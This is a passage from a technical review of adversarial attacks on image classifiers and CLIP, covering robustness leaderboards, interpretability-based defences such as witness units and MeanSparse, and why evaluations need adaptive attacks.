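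Setting the same 495 features to zero and then attacking CLIP with PGD would test whether PGD and written-word attacks share a mechanism. If PGD worked as well as before, its errors wouldn't depend on the features that make written words so effective. That result seems likely, because a PGD perturbation contains no readable text.

### Perturbations that fool one network but not its twins

Written words and faint noise are so different that separate mechanisms would surprise nobody. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a sharper contrast between perturbations with the same network, images and size limit. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with ten twins of the same design that started from different random weights. He then ran PGD on a combined loss,

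$$L(\theta,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(\theta_i,x',y),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $\theta_i$ are the weights of twin $i$. Lowering the first term moves the original network towards the target class $t$, while lowering the second keeps the twins on the true class $y$.

He tested these perturbations on another new ResNet-18 that hadn't been used in the attack. He also repeated the fixed-target version of the relabelling experiment. In this version, a network that learns from the perturbations labels clean photographs correctly, while one that learns from the visible objects labels each photograph as the next class on the list. The table gives results for a limit of 8/255.

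| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Original network gives the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on relabelled images gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on relabelled images gives the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both kinds of perturbation fool the original network almost every time, but Nakkiran's do not transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing from them. Successful perturbations therefore cannot all work by adding patterns that are useful in the data. At least two kinds must exist, one that carries something other networks share or can learn from and one that exploits a quirk of a single trained network.

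The extra term may exaggerate the contrast. It rewards any change that makes the twins more confident in the true class, so the perturbation may add evidence for "cat" to a cat picture. That would make it even harder for a new network to learn about deer from these pictures. But the original network classifies them as "deer" despite this evidence, so something specific to that network must cause the error. Crawford and colleagues' measurements suggest that such perturbations also arise without the extra term when the size limit is very small.

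Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result in their reply and pointed out that Nakkiran's images fit their own finding that networks learn less from perturbations that transfer less.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile clues. The images were entirely black or white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, and none of the main views would have predicted it from the features in the data.

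Nakkiran didn't examine activations, so his two kinds of perturbation may still pass through the same layers and channels. He suspects that ordinary PGD mixes the two kinds, with each step moving the image partly towards the target class and partly in a direction that means nothing outside that one network.

### The comparison that would decide the matter

A common mechanism would have to explain perturbations that work on only one image or on nearly all of them, errors that other networks may or may not share, and attacks that add a legible word to the image. Every successful attack, by definition, moves the activations in a direction that favours the wrong class. A useful explanation would have to be based on something more specific in the network, which an investigator can measure beforehand and whose removal weakens every attack.

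None of the main views explains all the attacks described here. Overlapping features might explain PGD, universal perturbations and Nakkiran's quirks, but CLIP's response to "trash" doesn't require accidental overlap. The growth of small errors can't fully explain a patch that starts out as a large change. A single mechanism for everything that people call an attack therefore looks unlikely. Whether PGD, FGSM and universal perturbations share a mechanism is still an open question, and the interference and feature views both remain candidates.

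Park and colleagues came closest to settling the question because they held almost everything constant, but they compared how perturbations behave rather than what they do to activations. Kotyan and Vargas examined the inside of networks, but the two attacks they compared differed in several ways. A better experiment would use one network and one set of photographs, with several attacks aimed at the same wrong class. CLIP would be a good choice because written words can also fool it, although Nakkiran's attack would require training more copies of the network. The investigator would adjust each attack until the wrong class led by the same margin. The experiment would also include harmless controls, such as random noise, a plain grey patch and an irrelevant word.

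For each attack, the investigator would record the change in activations at every layer and use activation patching to find a small set of components that restores the right answer. The investigator would then try each set on all the other attacks. If the components that repair PGD errors also repair those caused by adversarial patches, universal perturbations and words, the attacks share a mechanism, or at least a route through the network. If each set repairs only its own attack, Kotyan and Vargas are right. The result could also be mixed, for example if PGD and universal perturbations share components that patches and words don't use.

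## Whether understanding the internal effect makes networks more robust

Kotyan and Vargas wanted to understand attacks more deeply because they expected this to lead to better defences. Optimists share that hope, arguing that people can remove a mechanism once they identify it. Some experiments support this view. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their small networks enough dimensions to keep the classes apart, the adversarial examples disappeared. When Joseph and colleagues switched off about 1% of the SAE features in CLIP, misleading words caused fewer errors. A repair aimed at the cause might also protect against attacks not used in training, and it might reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does.

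Sceptics point out that, in ordinary image classifiers, nearly all the robustness that has survived strong attacks comes from adversarial training, helped by more data and larger networks. Adversarial training works without anyone knowing which channels or features carry an error.

### Robustness from data and scale

Researchers usually compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including two versions of Auto-PGD and one attack that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The table shows some of the main advances on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, starting with the network of Mądry and colleagues. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels in each layer, and the synthetic images come from image generators.

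| Year | Network | Data added to CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

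Extra data seems to account for much of the gain. A WideResNet-70-16 trained without it in 2020 scored 57.1%, 13.6 points below the 2023 network of the same design, although the training methods also differed in other ways.

The last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who fitted curves relating robust accuracy to network size and the amount and quality of the data. They predicted from these curves that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Human accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. If so, a limit of 8/255 is already large enough to violate the convention that permitted changes don't alter the correct answer.

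In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 network as first on the leaderboard. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a higher score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They used an almost standard recipe, so it is easy to see where the gains came from.

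| Vision transformer | Training epochs | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

All four used synthetic images. In a separate test with the smaller network, Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training. The network withstood 40 steps of PGD on 56.9% of test images when trained without synthetic images, and on 73.8% when they made up 90% of the training data. Vision transformers easily overfit small datasets, so other designs may gain less from extra data.

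On ImageNet, the leaderboard limits perturbations to 4/255. Its highest score is 62.12%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The network with that score uses MeanSparse, an added module whose CIFAR results did not hold up under stronger attacks. The record before MeanSparse was 59.56%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

These numbers are also a problem for sceptics. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on a quarter of the images, and going from 50 million synthetic images to 300 million, with a larger network, added only three points. Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. The top robust ImageNet model classifies 78.8% of them correctly, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but when Bunzel compared robust and ordinary ImageNet models of the same design, the average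 gap was still 8.5 points.

Understanding the mechanism has also helped a little more than sceptics suggest. Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM, a one-step attack, from their linear explanation, which is probably only partly right. FGSM takes so little computation that it can generate adversarial examples throughout training, and this helped make adversarial training, the most successful defence, practical. The explanation led to a faster attack, but it didn't identify anything inside the network to repair.

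### Robust networks look different inside

Adversarial training changes what a network represents. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues tried to rebuild photographs from their last-layer activations, as Ilyas and colleagues did to clean their training data. The results resembled the original photographs when the network was adversarially trained, but usually looked nothing like them when it was an ordinary network. Images that strongly activated a single unit of the adversarially trained network also tended to show recognisable patterns.

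Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They cut test images into squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys shapes but keeps local textures. The robust networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones on these images, but lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when the textures were changed and the shapes kept. Some of the robust networks described earlier also represented fewer features per dimension, though Bereska and colleagues found that this varies with the task and network size.

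The saliency maps differ too. An ordinary network's map looks like scattered dots, whereas a robust network's map often shows the outline of the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why, starting with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $x\cdot z$. Its saliency map is $z$, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes has the length

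$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the map. The right-hand side measures how closely the two line up, and Etmann and colleagues call it the alignment. For an image with just two pixels, (3, 4), a map pointing along (3, 4) gives a distance of 5. A map along (1, 0) gives 3, and one along (4, −3) gives 0. The more the map resembles the image, the further an attacker has to move it.

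A neural network differs from this because its slope changes with the image, it usually has more than two classes, and its units add constants (biases) to their totals. Etmann and colleagues prove that biases matter even if one ignores the changing slope. In most ReLU networks without biases, the distance estimated from the slope at the image still equals an alignment, if the map shows the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival. With biases, the estimated distance and the alignment can differ.

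To test the connection, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, varying the penalty's strength to produce networks of different robustness. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. The median alignment rose with the median robustness. On handwritten digits it also rose, then levelled off. None of these networks had trained on adversarial examples, so clear maps aren't just a by-product of training on attacks.

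### Which way the causation runs

In a linear classifier without a bias, alignment and robustness are the same number, so it makes no sense to ask whether alignment causes robustness. With a bias, they can differ. For example, the image (3, 4) and the saliency map (3, 4) give a score of 25 and a distance to the boundary of 5. Adding a bias of −24 reduces the score to 1 and the distance to 1/5 = 0.2, but the map still looks exactly like the image. A network can therefore have a saliency map that matches the image and almost no robustness.

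The experiments of Etmann and colleagues can't show whether alignment causes robustness or the reverse in real networks, because one penalty changed both. A better test is to change the maps directly and see whether robustness improves. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, a 2020 paper, did this by training networks to have gradients that look like natural images. On RobustBench, its network classifies 93.79% of clean images correctly, but only 0.26% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* instead pushed the activations of different classes apart, and its RobustBench accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.28%.

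So making a network resemble a robust one in a single respect doesn't make it robust. Aligned maps seem to result from robustness, or from whatever produces it, so optimising for them doesn't change what causes them.

Reliance on shape is a more plausible cause. In the invented classifier with one measurement of shape and one of texture, using shape alone would give 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 83.4% after the worst change of 8/255. The classifier would lose a good deal of accuracy but become hard to attack. But Zhang and Zhu compared networks that already differed in robustness, so their comparison doesn't show that relying on shape caused the difference. To test that, someone would have to shift a network towards shape without adversarial training and then attack it.

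### Units that people can name

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Tao and colleagues tried to turn internal findings directly into a defence, a detector for attacks on face recognition. They looked for units tied to features that people can name, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and called these units witnesses. They then built a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other units. If the two versions disagree about whose face it is, the detector flags the image as a possible attack. The idea is that a correct answer should depend on nameable features and so stay the same in the second version, while an attack works through other units.

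Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, give the rule for strengthening a witness with activation $v$:

$$v'=\epsilon v+\Big(1-e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)v .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 1.15, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations, and $\min$ is presumably the lowest of those activations. A smaller $\beta$ makes the larger activations grow more. An activation two standard deviations above the lowest grows by a factor of 1.18 at the default $\beta$ of 60 and by a factor of 1.48 at a $\beta$ of 5.

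In 2019, Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker who takes the detector into account can defeat it. The attacked image makes both versions of the network give the same wrong label, so they agree and the detector does not flag the image.

When Ma and Ye re-examined the detector, they also found that it may not have worked as reported even against the original attacks. They couldn't reproduce the published detection rates with the default setting, and could match them only by choosing a different $\beta$ for different attacks.

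| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate with $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Glasses, first version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterated FGSM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender doesn't know which attack will be used, so can't tune the detector to it. The results also changed with the operating system and the software framework, though Ma and Ye checked this on only a few images.

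Ma and Ye then used Carlini's published code to make 6,705 attacked images and set $\beta$ to 5. The detector caught all 1,320 images that fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that the network still identified correctly, or 92%. (These were failed attacks, so the rate for untouched photographs may be lower.) These counts are evidence against Ma and Ye's suggestion that the detector can work if somebody tunes it well, because a detector that flagged every image would also have caught all 1,320.

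The strengthened version did not recover the right name in any of the 1,320 cases. If the attacks had left the evidence from eyes, noses and mouths intact and only outweighed it, strengthening that evidence should have helped at least sometimes. But a setting of 5 may distort the network so much that it changes almost any answer. The test also wasn't adaptive, because Carlini's code was written for a $\beta$ of 60, and an attacker who knew about the new value would make new images.

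### Fine-tuning CLIP without adding features

Sparse autoencoders offer a less crude way to use internal features. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used one to control what a network learns. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but often worse at related images, such as drawings of the same objects. Morelli and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning overwrites useful features, so they trained an SAE on the original network and added two penalties to the fine-tuning loss:

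$$\lambda_1\|\Delta h-D\,\Delta z\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\text{ inactive before}}|z_k| .$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to an image's final activations, $\Delta z$ is the change in its SAE features, and $p$ is the number of features in the SAE. The first term penalises any change that the SAE's features can't describe. The second penalises features that the original network didn't use for that image. The network can still give its existing features more or less weight. In one example, the original network labelled a pirate ship as a schooner. Fine-tuning with the penalties raised the feature for pirate ships above the one for schooners, and the label became correct.

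| Method | ImageNet | Average on four related collections | SAE features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| Penalty on $\|\Delta h\|^2$ | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE penalties | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

The method adds only about 5% to the computing time. It clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning, but so does the plain penalty in the third row, which limits the total change to the activations and needs no knowledge of features. The 0.1-point difference between the two methods is no larger than the variation between training runs. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over direct penalties is marginal and say the main advantage is control over how the features change.

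The SAE penalties do best against the plain penalty on wildlife photographs, a task on which the original CLIP does badly. On photographs from outside the training conditions, they scored 38.1 against the plain penalty's 34.7, though the score varied by 1.6 between runs. The choice of SAE also matters, since keeping 32 features active per image instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, lowered accuracy on one of the related collections from 52.6% to 46.3%.

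None of these tests involves an attack. In this line of work, "robust" means accurate on images that differ from the training data, and a network can be very accurate on such images and still fail under PGD. The tests therefore don't show whether the method helps against adversarial perturbations. The second penalty is relevant to them because it discourages new features from appearing, but it acts during fine-tuning and on ordinary photographs, so an attacker can still activate any feature the finished network can represent.

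### Removing small variations after training

MeanSparse was designed to counter adversarial perturbations, and other researchers have tested it much harder. It is based on the idea that small variations of a channel around its mean contribute little to accuracy but are very useful to an attacker. After training, it adds a step that replaces activations near a channel's mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 1.0 and the threshold is 0.3, then 1.2 becomes 1.0, while 1.5 is unchanged. This should remove many small changes before they can add up.

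RobustBench reports two scores for each entry, one under AutoAttack and one under the strongest attack anyone has tried. The next table compares these scores for networks with MeanSparse and for a robust network with a neural ODE block, a module meant to make the network's activations settle towards stable points. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate leaderboard for that 100-class dataset.

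| Module and images | Without the module | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the module raises the AutoAttack score, but the stronger attack brings it below the score of the network without the module. MeanSparse barely lowers accuracy on clean images (93.60% against 93.68% for the record network), but it doesn't seem to improve robustness either. For the ImageNet record of 62.12%, Bunzel gives only the AutoAttack score, so it is unclear whether the record would hold under the stronger attack.

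The replacement step explains how AutoAttack could miss so much. Near the mean, the step's output is constant, so the gradient through it is zero and gives a gradient attack no guidance. The stronger attack keeps the step when it runs the network, but calculates the gradient as if the step weren't there. The step can also help an attacker by amplifying small changes. With the same mean and threshold, raising an activation from 1.29 to 1.31 changes the output from 1.0 to 1.31, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.31. This might be why the scores are below those of the original networks, though nobody seems to have checked.

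Researchers keep proposing new modules. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) amplifies some activations and weakens others, and reports a gain of up to 4.99 points under a combination of attacks for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. It also tests with AutoAttack, but MeanSparse looked good under AutoAttack too, so a gain like this is weak evidence of robustness unless it holds under an attack designed for the module.

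One fairly solid gain in a large classifier comes from the denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues, which added about three percentage points of accuracy under attacks that took the blocks into account. The gains from channel suppression and from damping a vision transformer are less certain.

### Why the attack has to know the defence

True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. Nobody can try every perturbation, so a test measures something else, the share for which a particular attack fails:

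$$\text{measured accuracy}=\text{true robust accuracy}+\text{share of images the attack misses}.$$

A defence can raise the left side by increasing either term on the right, but the network becomes more robust only if the first term increases. If only the second increases, the harmful perturbations all still exist and the attack misses more of them. For MeanSparse on the record network, AutoAttack gave 75.28% and the stronger attack 73.10%, so AutoAttack missed harmful perturbations for at least 2.18% of the images.

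An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence to make the second term as small as possible. It may change the loss, replace a useless gradient or fool a detector along with the classifier. No fixed list of attacks can do this for every defence, so RobustBench invites outside adaptive evaluations in addition to AutoAttack. It also discourages defences that rely on randomness or run their own optimisation, since these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

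Some attack results reveal that a defence is hiding its weakness. Perturbations made for the network without the neural ODE block also fooled the network with it. If a direct attack on a network does worse than one made for a different network, the direct attack is missing perturbations that work. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, another entry on RobustBench, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Its score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under a longer attack that searched mainly without gradients.

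Defences based on internal findings are especially prone to this problem. They usually insert a component, such as a threshold, a mask or an SAE, where the attack seems to act. This disturbs the gradients the attack uses, whether or not the theory behind the defence is right.

Optimists can fairly reply that these failures don't refute their main claim. Witness units, image-like gradients and small variations around a mean all differ between clean and attacked images, or between ordinary and robust networks, but nobody had first shown that any of them causes the errors. If they are only by-products, changing them shouldn't be expected to make a network more robust.

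A convincing demonstration that understanding the internal effect improves robustness would begin with a prediction. Suppose a group believes that overlap between features in the middle layers of a ResNet causes most of its vulnerability to PGD. The group would measure the overlap, predict how much larger the smallest successful perturbation would become if the overlap were halved, and then halve it without adversarial training. As a control, it would change a second network by the same amount without altering the overlap. Other researchers would then attack both networks with full knowledge of the changes, using gradients, gradient-free searches, and perturbations crafted against the original network.

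If the smallest successful perturbation grew by about the predicted amount in the first network and hardly at all in the second, greater difficulty in finding attacks would be a poor explanation for the growth. Activation patching could also test how the remaining successful attacks work. If they work through the same overlaps as before, the repair only made such attacks harder to find. If they work another way, the repair blocked attacks through those overlaps.

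Even then, adversarial training with the same data and computing time might have done as well. If so, the group's explanation would be right but of little practical use, at least for perturbations of the kind used in training. The group's repair would be more useful if it also protected the network against patches or perturbations bounded in a different norm, which adversarial training on $L_\infty$ perturbations doesn't directly address.
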